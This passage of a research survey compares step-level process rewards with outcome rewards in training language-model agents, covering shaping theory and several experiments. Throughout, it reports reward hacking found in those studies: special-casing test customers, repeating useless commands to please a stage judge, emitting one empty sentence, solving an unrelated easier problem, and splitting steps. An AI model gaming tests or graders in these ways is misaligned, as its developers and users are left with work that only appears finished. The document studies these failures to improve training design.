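Padding cannot raise the minimum, which is one reason to prefer it. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) also points out that using the minimum keeps the total within the range of a single score. But the minimum discourages any step that the grader might mark down, such as an honest experiment. It also makes what the agent does after a bad step matter less, because once one step has scored 0.1, later steps can score anything above 0.1 without changing the minimum. In the paper's version, steps after the worst one earn nothing, so carefully undoing a mistaken edit earns no more than ignoring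 it. This drawback is more serious for agents, which often have to recover from mistakes, than for mathematical proofs.

Training usually subtracts a baseline, such as GRPO's group mean, and this can bring back a preference about length. Suppose it subtracts 0.1 for every step, and two attempts each have step rewards that total 0.4. An attempt with two steps ends up with 0.2 and one with ten steps with −0.6, so the policy learns to use fewer, larger steps. Models in Cheng and colleagues' experiments learned to exploit incentives like these.

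### Ruling out an aim changes the optimum

In the example with four aims, the model that aimed to fix the bug averaged 0.80 on the tests and the other three averaged 0.95. Cancelling step rewards with a starting estimate of 0.2 would lower these totals to 0.60 and 0.75. The gap is still 0.15, so gaming the tests has the same advantage as before. Impressing the step grader also doesn't raise the model's total. At the optimum, then, cancelling step rewards don't rule out any aim or add a new exploit.

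To rule out test-gaming, a step reward has to lower the total reward for gaming relative to the total for honest work, so it can't cancel out of the total. The grader's judgements, including its mistaken ones, then affect which behaviour earns the most reward. A much better grader would reduce the harm from mistakes, but it wouldn't remove this trade-off.

Ng and colleagues proved a partial converse, that any other kind of added reward may make a worse policy optimal unless developers can assume something about the environment. Bahrpeyma says people sometimes misread this to mean that all useful step rewards must have the cancelling form. Other forms can be faithful to the original reward in particular environments, but none is faithful in all of them. However, developers whose tests are flawed have good reason to depart from that reward.

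Designers can limit how far step rewards depart from the outcome reward. If passing the tests earns 1 point and the step scores can add a total of at most 0.5, no failed attempt can outscore a successful one. The step grader then affects only the ranking among attempts that pass and the ranking among attempts that fail. It can score a genuine repair above code that special-cases the tests when both pass, but it can't raise a correct repair that a faulty test rejects above an attempt that passes.

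*SHAPE* (2026), a method for training language models to reason, makes a compromise of this sort to discourage long answers. It starts with a cancelling reward but discounts the next potential more heavily when a segment of reasoning is longer, so a long segment must improve the estimate more to be worthwhile. This changes the optimal policy, but the paper proves that correct solutions still earn more than incorrect ones.

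### When training stops short of the optimum

The guarantee concerns which policies are best, but real training stops before it finds the best one. Two rewards with the same optimum can therefore lead to different policies in practice.

Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for simple learners that store each action's value in a table, adding a cancelling reward has the same effect on updates as starting with the potentials already in the table. The potential therefore works much like the priors that Mallen and Shlegeris describe. Bahrpeyma cautions that the equivalence does not automatically extend to neural networks. According to lecture slides from Brown University (2024), a bad potential can slow learning and waste exploration, but the damage is limited because the optimum stays the same.

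An exact cancelling reward would do almost nothing under some methods for training language models. In GRPO, adding −0.2 to every attempt lowers the group mean by 0.2 and leaves every advantage unchanged. In a policy-gradient method that credits each action with all the rewards after it, the extra credit at each step is −Φ of the current state, whichever action the agent takes, so the average update stays the same and only its noise changes.

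The potential has more influence when training gives an action credit for only the next few rewards. An action that raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.9 then receives the +0.4, while a later action receives the −0.9, so the grader's errors no longer cancel in the credit given to the action that exploited them.

For such reasons, papers on practical methods tend to claim less than the theorem proves. *TACO* (2026), which trains agents to use tools, describes its step signal as changing where credit flows and how fast. The method adjusts rewards across a group of attempts and only approximates the value of a state, so the paper treats the theorem as support for the design and not as a guarantee. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026), which takes step rewards from proof-checking software, likewise uses the cancelling form as an ideal to imitate.

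Early training could plausibly affect the agent's aims. Suppose special-casing the test customers raises the grader's estimate immediately, while a real repair doesn't raise it for six steps. If training credits each action mainly with the few rewards that follow it, the agent may get most of its early successes from special cases and soon stop attempting real repairs. A potential that rises when the agent finds the cause of the bug might make real repairs common before special cases are. The optimal policy is the same under both potentials, so the theorem can't be used to predict which aim would result.

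### Whether final results carry enough information

A separate line of theory concerns how many attempts a learner needs if it sees only outcomes. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step*, by Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, assumes that each step has a true reward and that the outcome is the sum of these rewards. A learner with outcome data sees only the sum, but it can use half of the data to fit a reward model whose step scores add up to the observed totals. It can then use the model to label the steps in the other half and apply any algorithm designed for step labels.

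How well this works depends on *coverage*, which is how thoroughly the data include the situations that a new policy would encounter. For each situation and action, one compares how often the new policy gets there with how often the policy that collected the data did. The largest ratio is C. If the new policy edits the date module at step 5 in 30% of attempts and the old one did so in 3%, C is at least 10. Leaving out a logarithmic term, the error in predicting the new policy's reward is at most proportional to:

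H^(3/2) · √(C / n)

H is the number of steps and n is the number of trajectories. Surprisingly, C compares single steps. Suppose each of 40 steps offers two options, the data come from random choices, and the new policy always takes the first option. If the situation at each step doesn't depend on earlier choices, C is 2. But the new policy's complete trajectory is 2^40 (about 1.1 trillion) times as likely under that policy as in the data. Outcome labels don't require coverage of whole trajectories, even though errors on different steps could cancel within a total. The proof relies on many attempts passing through the same state and then continuing differently. Errors that cancel in one attempt usually don't cancel in another, which reveals them.

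This helps less with language-model agents. Their state includes all the previous text, so two attempts rarely pass through the same state, and the ratio for single steps is essentially the ratio for whole trajectories. The same ratio applies to step labels, so the comparison between the two kinds of data still holds, but it doesn't show that either kind is enough in practice.

Learning from outcomes is "no harder" only up to polynomial factors in the number of steps, H, and these factors can be large. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) shows that with good coverage a learner needs on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories to get within ε of the best policy. Doubling the number of steps can therefore require 16 times as many trajectories for the same ε.

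They also show that the way step results combine into an outcome matters. If an attempt succeeds only when every step succeeds, a learner may need on the order of 2^H trajectories even with good coverage. The task is like opening a combination lock with 40 dials that gives no sign of progress until all are right. Fixing a bug is usually more forgiving, because the agent can undo a mistake.

Learners that explore for themselves face a similar limit. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an efficient algorithm for learning from outcomes under a related coverage condition. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes alone takes exponentially many attempts in d, the number of dimensions in the reward function, while learning from step rewards takes roughly d² attempts. So step rewards can provide far more usable information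 in some problems, even when both kinds of reward are perfectly accurate.

### Advantages as step rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove which step scores developers can safely derive from outcomes. An action's *advantage* is how much it improves on what some reference policy would have done:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected reward if the agent takes action a in state s and the reference policy chooses every action after that. V(s) is the expected reward if the reference policy chooses the action in s as well. GRPO's advantage compares whole attempts rather than single actions.

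The advantages that a policy collects over an attempt add up, on average, to its expected reward minus the reference policy's expected reward. The reference policy's expected reward is fixed, so the policy that collects the most total advantage also has the highest true reward. This holds for any reference policy, even a poor one. It is closely related to the result by Ng and colleagues, since an advantage is the expected value of the original reward plus a cancelling reward with Φ = V.

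Using Q as the step reward can fail. In a coding version of the proof's two-step example, the agent first chooses between rewriting a module and patching it. The rewrite is worth 1 if finished well and 0 if finished badly, and the patch is worth 2/3 if finished well and 1/2 if finished badly. The reference policy chooses the rewrite and would finish either option badly. The table shows the reward the agent gets if it finishes well.

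| First move | True reward | Sum of Q | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Patch | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximizes the sum of Q chooses the patch and loses 1/3 of a point, because the sum includes the patch's expected value at the first step and then includes the result again. Monte Carlo step labels are estimates of Q, so adding them up can lead to the same mistake.

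Advantages are safe only if they are accurate. When developers take differences between estimates of Φ, the errors cancel, but the errors of a model trained to output advantages directly can add up. If it overrates one kind of step by 0.02, an agent that takes 40 of these steps gains 0.8, almost as much as it would for passing the tests. The bound on lost reward in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* likewise grows with the number of steps.

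These theorems treat the true reward as given and measure success by how much of it a policy receives. If the tests accept special cases, the theorems describe how efficiently an agent can learn to pass those tests. Two agents that take the same actions for different reasons receive the same reward, so the theorems can't be used to tell them apart. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit behavioural data equally well, even when the data are unlimited.

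### Scores from the tests and scores from a separate judge

The earlier patch, which returns the right dates only for the customers in the tests, can earn a reward for progress although the bug is still there. If four of eight sampled continuations pass the tests before the patch and all eight pass after it, the estimated chance of passing rises from 0.5 to 1, and the agent receives a reward of 0.5. Sampling 800 continuations would take a hundred times as much compute and only measure the chance of passing the tests more precisely.

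The same applies to other scores that developers compute from the outcome check. *AutoPSV* (2024) trains a model on whether final answers are correct and proves that, with ideal training, the model's score for a partial solution estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer. It then labels steps by how the score changes. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trains on Monte Carlo step labels. These scores help with learning because they can show where an attempt started to go right or wrong, as judged by the final check.

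A separate judge could read the patch, notice that other customers will still get the wrong dates, and score it 0.1. But the judge might reject a legitimate exception for a customer whose contract sets a special date, or accept the test-only patch because a comment describes it as a general fix. If the judge sees the test results, it may rely on them, making its score less independent than it seems.

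The judge's score may still not affect which behavior is optimal. If developers use the score as Φ in a cancelling reward, the patch lowers it from 0.5 to 0.1, and the agent loses 0.4. But when the attempt ends, the agent loses only 0.1 instead of 0.5, so it gets the 0.4 back. Even with a perfect judge, the tests alone would determine how the patch's total reward compares with that of an honest repair. To make the patch earn less than an honest repair, developers have to let the judge's score change the total, as the bottom-right cell of the table shows.

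| Source of the score | Added in the cancelling form | Added directly |
|---|---|---|
| The tests | The test-only patch stays as profitable as before. Learning may be faster. | The patch still scores well, and the aggregation rule adds incentives of its own. |
| A separate judge | The patch stays as profitable as before, though training may reach honest repairs sooner. | The patch can lose to an honest repair if the judge recognizes it. The judge's errors also affect what is optimal. |

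## Training experiments in which step rewards improved the work

The first thorough comparison of outcome and process feedback for language models used school mathematics, where people can check every line of a solution. More recent experiments train agents, and most of them measure only whether the agent completes its task.

### Sound reasoning in school mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, which is the share of problems the model gets wrong, and trace error, which is the share of correct answers it reaches through at least one step that human raters judged wrong. One such solution included the claim that "there are 2 days in a day" and still arrived at the right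 number of face masks.

The headline result, a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, compares two very different systems. The 14.0% comes from PaLM-540B, an earlier and larger model that was given only a few worked examples in its prompt. The 3.4% comes from DeepMind's model after it was trained to imitate human-written solutions and then trained against a reward model. That reward model had learned only from final answers, so the system with the lowest trace error used no human judgements of the model's own steps.

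The table compares versions of DeepMind's model. For each problem, each version wrote 96 solutions and chose one by majority vote or with a reward model. The figures in brackets include only the errors that both raters marked.

| Training | How it chose a solution | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9%) |
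| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8%) |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1%) |
| Reinforcement learning on an outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6%) |
| Imitating human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6%) |
| Imitating human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5%) |
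| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on final answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5%) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on an outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0%) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5%) |

The top two rows support the study's best-known finding. The model trained on final answers alone got a similar number of problems right as the model trained to imitate human solutions, but the imitating model reasoned better. The process feedback in this comparison was complete solutions to copy, not scores for the model's own steps.

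The third and fourth rows come closer to testing rewards, because both versions started from the same model and chose solutions in the same way. In each round of training, the model wrote 96 solutions to a problem and learned to imitate the ones that the researchers kept. Keeping every solution with a correct answer led to a trace error of 12.4%, while keeping the solution that the reward model scored highest led to 5.5%. However, errors that both raters marked were slightly more common in the second version.

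Among models that had first imitated human solutions, the reward made almost no difference to trace error. Only the policy in the last row trained on a PRM's scores. At each step, the model wrote 96 candidates, kept the one with the highest score and continued from it. Its trace error was 3.8%, no better than the 3.7% from training on final answers.

Even a reward model trained on outcomes improved the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues found that its verdicts agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but only 77% of the time with the outcome labels it had learned from. They suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to the right answer. In the billing program, by contrast, code that special-cases the test customers passes the tests.

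They also tried the models on pre-algebra problems from MATH, a harder dataset. Every model got between 60% and 70% of the answers wrong, with no clear trend by type of feedback.

OpenAI's study the following year, *Let's Verify Step by Step*, was much larger, but it tested reward models rather than policies. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to MATH problems. A PRM trained on these labels chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM chose a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes and 61.3% for a majority vote.

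OpenAI had trained the two reward models on different solutions, so it also ran a smaller experiment that varied only the labels. The model trained on step labels again did better. Both experiments measured only whether the chosen answers were correct.

### Rewards at three levels for software agents

By 2026, researchers were training agents on step rewards for much longer tasks. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, give an agent three kinds of reward:

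- The outcome reward is +1 if the finished work passes the task's tests and −1 if it fails.
- The stage reward is +1 if the agent achieves the goal of a stage and −1 if it doesn't. The stages of a bug fix are exploring the code, reproducing the fault, fixing it, verifying the fix and preparing the final patch.
- The tool-call reward is −1 for a pointless action, such as running the same command for the third time in a row, and 0 for anything else. Because it is never positive, an agent can't earn more by making extra tool calls.

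The agent first writes a plan. Another language model translates the plan into conditions that each stage must meet, written in Lean, a programming language for machine-checked proofs. The same model also assigns each of the agent's steps to a stage. Code checks whatever conditions it can, and a language model judges the rest, such as whether a change addresses the cause of the bug. Lean can guarantee that the system combines these judgements correctly, but not that the judgements are right.

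Each step's reward is:

r = outcome reward + w · stage reward

The weight w is 0.5 if the attempt passes and 0.2 if it fails, so steps in a passing attempt earn 1.5 or 0.5, and steps in a failing attempt earn −0.8 or −1.2. As with the earlier capped step scores, a good stage can't lift a failing attempt above a passing one. A step with a tool-call penalty earns −1 or less, even in an attempt that passes. Training then compares each step with the steps that other attempts took in the same stage.

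The stage and tool-call rewards apply only if none of the attempts in a group pass or at least 75% of them do. In all other groups, every step gets only the outcome reward. If every attempt fails, the outcome rewards are all the same, so GRPO can't use them to compare attempts, but the stage rewards still show which attempts got further. Wang and colleagues limit the stage reward so that an agent gains less by fooling the judge.

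The limits also reduce how much the stage reward could narrow an agent's aims. Suppose half of the attempts at the billing bug pass, some of them by special-casing the test customers. The attempts that special-case the customers then earn as much as the real repairs. If 90% of the attempts pass instead, a judge that detects special-casing can reduce the reward for that stage from 1.5 to 0.5.

In the best-known result, a model with 27 billion parameters reached 77.3% on TerminalBench-2.1, a set of command-line tasks, up from 69.6% before this training. That comparison can't separate the effect of the step rewards from that of more training. A better test used a model with 9 billion parameters and compared the full method, which has three rewards, with GRPO on outcome rewards alone. On software bugs, the outcome-only model improved for about 15 updates, but by the 20th it had fallen back to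 roughly where it started. The model with all three rewards improved steadily over 30 updates. It also did better on command-line tasks, where it passed the best outcome-only version within the first 30 of 80 updates.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the outcome-only run deteriorated because it reinforced faulty steps in successful attempts. Because that run collapsed, part of the gap may come from unstable training that developers could fix without step rewards.

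They also tested the method with parts removed. Without the tool-call penalties, success on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, fell from 56.0% to 49.4%. Removing the planning stage from an untrained model lowered its success from 44.0% to 42.4%. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the stage reward, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from that reward.

The penalties are meant to stop an agent from satisfying the stage judge without making progress. Wang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a stage calls for repeated attempts to fix and retest, but the agent just runs the same test command several times, which the judge might count as persistence. When they removed the penalties, the policy learned similar behaviour. It repeated commands that only read files or printed text, and it repeated commands 66.8% more often than the untrained model.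 With the penalties, they saw almost none of this.

To estimate how often the stage rewards were wrong, the researchers had Claude Fable 5.1 review 5,912 of them, and it disagreed with 4.84%. They checked 60 of its verdicts and found no mistakes. Even so, the run without penalties shows that a policy can learn to exploit such a judge.

A chess task shows both the value of stage rewards and one of their limits. The agent had to write a program that lists every legal move. At four points in training, it achieved the goals of 2 of 8 stages, 4 of 7, 5 of 6 and finally 5 of 5, while the outcome reward stayed at −1 until the fourth point. The stage rewards could therefore reflect progress that the outcome reward did not. At the third point, however, the judge approved the final verification stage although the program still failed two of the task's four tests. The agent's own checks had passed but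 missed an illegal castling move.

### Other graders for agents

Three other projects from 2026 used language models to grade agents in quite different ways.

*PRO-CUA* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that browse the web. At each step, the agent proposes several actions, and a language model grades each one as good or bad. The model sees a screenshot with the target of the click marked on it, but nobody carries out the action. This resembles Karnofsky's proposal to judge steps before they can affect anything. The reward depends on the proposed action, not on the reasoning the agent writes before it, so a sensible click earns the same reward whatever the stated reason.

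*SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) trains software agents using a rubric for each bug. The rubric might list which files should matter, what kind of change the bug needs and whether the agent should avoid repeating uninformative tests. Han and colleagues call their grader a process reward model, but during training it gives one score to the whole finished attempt. The score therefore rewards good working habits without showing which steps were good. An attempt that passes the tests always receives a higher reward than one that fails.

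Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*, train agents that operate desktop programs through screenshots and clicks. Their grader divides an attempt into groups of actions with the same subgoal, such as opening the settings menu. It scores each action and each group on a scale from 0 to 1, and combines the two scores:

r = action score × (0.1 + 0.9 × group score)

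An action therefore earns a high reward only if it scores well and its subgoal is useful. Reasonable exploration earns partial credit, and backing out of a wrong menu can earn more. This avoids some of the unfair penalties that Qiu and colleagues found in general-purpose PRMs. Training adds these step rewards, at half weight, to the usual outcome advantage.

| Study | Grader | Baseline | Task success, baseline → new method | Evidence that the grader agrees with people |
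|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-4B or GPT-5-mini, judging each proposed action | Step rewards for matching an action from a successful attempt | 34.7% → 42.4% on the WebVoyager benchmark (4B model) | Indirect: results after training on its scores |
| Han and colleagues | A model trained to score finished attempts against a rubric | Reinforcement learning on test results alone | 36.2% → 38.9% (4B model) and 61.1% → 63.5% (30B model) on SWE-Bench-Verified | Indirect: learned from test results and a language model's preferences |
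| Shang and colleagues | Qwen3.6-27B, judging actions and subgoals | GRPO on outcome rewards alone | 30.4% → 34.5% on three desktop programs | 81.2% accuracy on key actions; F1 of 40.1 at finding errors among all steps |

The gain on WebVoyager came mostly from using more data. The baseline needs a correct action to compare against, so it can learn only from successful attempts. The language-model grader can also score actions in failed ones. When He and colleagues trained both methods on the same successful attempts, the grader's advantage shrank from 7.7 percentage points to about 2. On another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, the 4B model did slightly worse with the grader than with the baseline (28.8% against 29.9%).

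He and colleagues also found that a strict grader and a lenient one trained almost equally good agents. GPT-5-mini approved about half of the actions and Qwen3-VL-4B more than 70%, but the agents trained with them scored within 0.2 points of each other. GRPO compares actions within a group, so a grader's leniency doesn't matter much unless it applies only to one kind of bad action.

The software agents improved by only 2 to 3 points, or 12 to 14 of the 500 bugs. They also used about 10% fewer tokens per bug, which suggests that the rubric discouraged wasted work. Han and colleagues report a further rise to 71.2% for the larger model when the grader helps it choose actions during the test, but that gain came from selection, not training.

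The desktop agents' success rates are averages of three evaluations of the same trained model, and the results varied by more than the 4.1-point gain. On 65 tasks outside the training set, average success rose from 6.2% to 9.2%, a difference of about two tasks.

Shang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how well a step grader agrees with people. In CUARewardBench, people marked important good and bad actions in attempts at desktop tasks. The grader matched their labels 81.2% of the time, but it still approved 26.8% of the bad actions. CUAStepBench is harder because people labelled every step. There the grader found 57% of the mistakes, and only 31% of the steps it flagged were mistakes, which gives a combined F1 score of 40.1.

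Of 65 disagreements between the grader and the human labels in CUARewardBench, 27 arose because the grader lacked knowledge of how the program worked, and 15 because it misread the screen or an interaction with it. For example, one agent had to open the latest bill in an email folder, and the grader gave it full marks for opening a March invoice when there was a receipt from December of the same year. Errors of this kind are likely to recur, so an agent could learn to exploit them.

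Shang and colleagues also changed how the grader divides an attempt, which affected both the grader's accuracy and the training results. The table gives results for LibreOffice Impress, a program for making slides.

| Step rewards | Grader's accuracy on key actions | Agent's success after training |
|---|---|---|
| None (outcome rewards alone) | – | 41.6% |
| Groups of five screenshots | 73.4% | 38.1% |
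| The whole attempt as one group | 75.4% | 41.6% |
| One group for each subgoal | 81.2% | 43.3% |

The agent trained with the most accurate grader did best, and the one trained with the least accurate grader did worse than an agent trained without step rewards. The differences are again small compared with the variation between evaluations, but they suggest that step rewards help only if the grader is accurate enough.

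### What better results can reveal about aims

All four agent projects measured task success. Some also measured efficiency or how often agents repeated commands, but none tested what goals the agents had learned by giving them a case where their possible goals conflict.

Narrowing would explain an increase in task success, because an agent that aims to do the job properly should complete more tasks, but an agent that aims only to pass tests would also succeed more often if step rewards helped it learn faster. The benchmark's tests may not distinguish these agents because, as Han and colleagues note, a patch that violates the intended behaviour can pass incomplete tests.

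An agent's success rate can rise while it learns to exploit its step grader. When Wang and colleagues trained a model without tool-call penalties, the share of bugs it solved rose from 44.0% to 49.4%, but it also learned to repeat useless commands to satisfy the stage judge. The second proxy hypothesis was true of that run, though developers who looked only at the success rate would have seen an improvement. Adding the penalties removed the exploit, which raised success further.

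Trace error is more informative because it compares only attempts that reached the right answer. These attempts all earn the full outcome reward, so differences in their reasoning are evidence of how the model learned to earn it. Suppose two agents each pass the tests on 80 of 100 bugs, and reviewers find that the first special-cased the tests in 16 of its passing repairs and the second in only 4. Their trace errors are 20% and 5%. If the agents' training differed only in the use of step rewards, this would be evidence that those rewards had made an unintended strategy less common. The evidence would be stronger if the reviewers had no part in the training, because work that satisfied the step grader would not necessarily satisfy them.

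Uesato and colleagues' results are evidence of this kind, although imitating human solutions and choosing among answers reduced trace error more clearly than rewarding steps did. None of the agent projects has similar evidence. Shang and colleagues used human step labels to test their grader, but not to check whether the trained agent's steps had become sounder.

A model with a low trace error could still have any of several aims. A model whose goal is to please its readers will also write steps that they find convincing. Uesato and colleagues also caution that written reasoning may not match the computation inside the network. To separate these aims, researchers would need a case where they conflict, as when a mistaken test rejects a correct repair. In mathematics, this could be a problem with a wrong answer key that the model has seen.

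## Training experiments in which models satisfied the step grader and not the task

The agents in *Lean4AgenticRL* that learned to repeat useless commands still fixed more bugs. In other experiments, mostly in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, the step scores rose while the work got no better or became much worse.

### High scores for wrong answers

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model (1.5 billion parameters) with PRM scores as its only reward. The model practised on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is hard even for strong secondary-school students. They trained it with GRPO twice, using a different PRM each time. They also tracked how many problems the model got right, but this did not affect its reward.

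One of the PRMs, from Skywork, estimates the chance that an attempt will succeed, so the researchers used its score for the last step as the reward. During training, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3–4%. The policy's solutions became more elaborate but were still wrong.

The other PRM, from Alibaba's Qwen project, detects errors, so the researchers used the lowest step score as the reward. The reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates, while accuracy fell to 0%. The policy responded to every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step", which scored highly because it contains no mistake.

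Leaving out work can raise the minimum of a set of step scores, though padding can't. Suppose the PRM marks down each real step 10% of the time. A ten-step solution then has only a 35% chance of avoiding a low score, while an empty sentence almost always avoids one.

GRPO helps explain why the scores of wrong answers could rise so much, because it scales up even small score differences within a group of attempts. Suppose the policy makes four attempts, all wrong, and the PRM scores them 0.08, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.12. The top attempt gets an advantage of +1.41, the same as it would get if the scores were 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Training therefore strongly reinforces whatever made one wrong attempt score slightly higher than the others.

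Step rewards are supposed to help when every attempt in a group fails, as they do in *Lean4AgenticRL*. But such a group has no correct solution that could outscore a wrong one that the step grader scores highly.

### How much of the gain came from style

Tiwari and colleagues then tested what the policy had learned from the Skywork PRM. They took the policy's solutions to problems from the 2025 exam, which it had not trained on, and used a language model to reword them without changing the mathematics. Then they scored the solutions again.

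| Solutions | Average PRM score |
|---|---|
| Before training | 0.246 |
| After training | 0.641 |
| After training, reworded | 0.472 |

Training had raised the score by 0.395. Rewording removed 0.169, or 43% of the gain, so that part came from style. Tiwari and colleagues attribute the other 0.226 to content, but this doesn't mean the policy reasoned better, since its accuracy in training had stayed near zero. The policy may have learned to include the kinds of mathematical statements that the PRM scores highly, whether or not they led to the answer.

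The effect of style is surprising, because style had seemed to have almost no effect on the scores from a larger version of the Skywork PRM. In another test, the researchers made controlled changes to existing solutions or questions and measured how much the scores moved.

| Change | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Changing the numbers in the question but not in the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
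| Adding an unfounded assumption to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording lowered Skywork's scores for ordinary solutions by 0.02 on average, about an eighth of the drop for the trained policy's solutions. The two tests used different sizes of the PRM, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that developers can miss a weakness if they test a grader only on ordinary work. Training favors whatever wording the PRM scores highest, and ordinary solutions haven't gone through that selection.

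The Qwen PRM usually detected changed numbers and unfounded assumptions, but its scores hardly changed when the question was missing. It therefore can't have been checking very carefully whether solutions answered the question. The paper's description of which PRM did better on solutions paired with an unrelated question contradicts its averages.

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluent writing rather than verify reasoning. Their results suggest a weaker conclusion, because a PRM that responded only to fluency would not have responded to the changed numbers. In a separate test, a search using the PRMs' internal calculations found text that greatly raised the smallest PRM's scores for flawed solutions, but it had little success with two larger PRMs.

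The training runs come close to a worst case. The policy was weak and the problems were very hard, so it had few correct solutions to learn from, and no outcome reward penalized wrong answers. The researchers also trained against only two PRMs. The results show that a policy can raise its step scores almost without limit while learning nothing useful, but not how often this happens when a more capable policy trains on problems it can sometimes solve.

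### When the model decides what counts as a step

In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a stronger policy, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, on 17,000 problems. Their PRM is a language model that explains whether each step is correct and then gives a final verdict on the solution. Another model labelled the PRM's training data by checking every step 16 times and taking a majority vote, so the PRM could be trained without known correct answers. The researchers tried several ways of turning the PRM's judgements into a reward, and the policy found a different exploit for each.

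The simplest reward was 1 if the PRM's final verdict was yes and 0 if it was no. The policy learned to attempt the assigned problem and then solve an easier, unrelated one. In one case it answered a problem about walking speed incorrectly, then multiplied a small matrix by −1/2, and received the full reward. The average reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 updates, and accuracy on test problems fell to nearly zero.

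With a grader that gave a verdict without judging the steps, training went well for about 400 updates before it also collapsed. Judging every step gave no protection against this exploit, and training collapsed sooner with the grader that did so. The steps in the added problem may all have been correct, but they did not solve the problem the model was given.

Another version of the reward included the share of steps that the PRM marked as correct:

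reward = 0.6 × final verdict + 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps)

The policy responded by splitting simple operations into many small steps. It solved one problem in 19 steps at update 80 and in 39 steps at update 270. If each solution has one wrong step, the longer one's reward is only about 0.01 higher. But when all the final verdicts in a group are the same, GRPO can turn a difference that small into a large advantage.

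A third method gave each step a reward of +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps in the solution. Each step in a solution of ten correct steps earned 0.1, while a solution written as a single correct step earned 1 for that step. The policy learned to put whole solutions into one step.

The aggregation rules encourage splitting and merging steps, which was especially easy here because the policy itself marked where each step began and ended, so it could change the number of steps without changing the mathematics. An agent has less freedom if each tool call is a step, though it can still divide one command into several or combine several into a script.

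Rahman and colleagues stopped the policy from adding extra problems with a simple format rule. A solution earns nothing unless it has exactly one answer section and one marked final answer, with no text afterward. They also refer to step penalties as a defence against splitting and merging. With the format rule in place, training on the PRM's final verdict worked better than training on the correct answers:

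| Training | Average accuracy on six benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Imitation of worked solutions only | 34.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on correct answers | 43.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on a PRM that labels steps without explanations | 44.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on a PRM that explains its step labels | 47.4% |

On each of the two AIME exams in this comparison, the best PRM-trained policy beat the policy trained on correct answers by one problem. However, its average over 16 attempts per problem was also higher on all six benchmarks, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

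It is less clear why a fallible grader would work better than an answer key. The PRM might have rejected some solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning, which would be a case of narrowing. But Rahman and colleagues measured the trained policies only by their answers, so this is a guess. The best-performing reward also used the step labels only indirectly, through the final verdict that followed them.

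Another method used the step labels directly. It reinforced the correct steps in approved solutions and discouraged the incorrect steps in rejected ones. It averaged 44.0% on three of the benchmarks, compared with 41.1% for the final verdict alone. Without a penalty on steps, this method also led to splitting. As this exploit made the solutions longer, the PRM caught a smaller share of their mistakes.

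The researchers also tried rewarding the policy directly for agreeing with the majority of its own 16 attempts. This worked for about 150 updates, then collapsed because the policy learned to give the same wrong answer every time. Majority votes had been useful for labelling a fixed set of solutions, but became uninformative once the policy could influence the vote.

### Repeated criticism and broken tool calls

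Similar exploits can occur outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to act as a judge that reads two responses to a request, criticizes them and chooses the better one. With only two options, a judge can easily make the right choice for a bad reason. In tests of several existing models, 20–30% of the correct choices came with flawed criticism.

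To improve the criticism, the researchers rewarded the policy for making the same points as human reviewers, using another language model to compare the two sets of points. They first measured the share of the humans' points that the policy covered, and it learned to make as many points as possible. They then switched to a measure that also penalizes extra points. In long training runs, the policy began to repeat the same criticism many times. Its process reward went up, but its outputs became very long and it chose the better response less often. The researchers then instructed the comparison model to check for repetition first.

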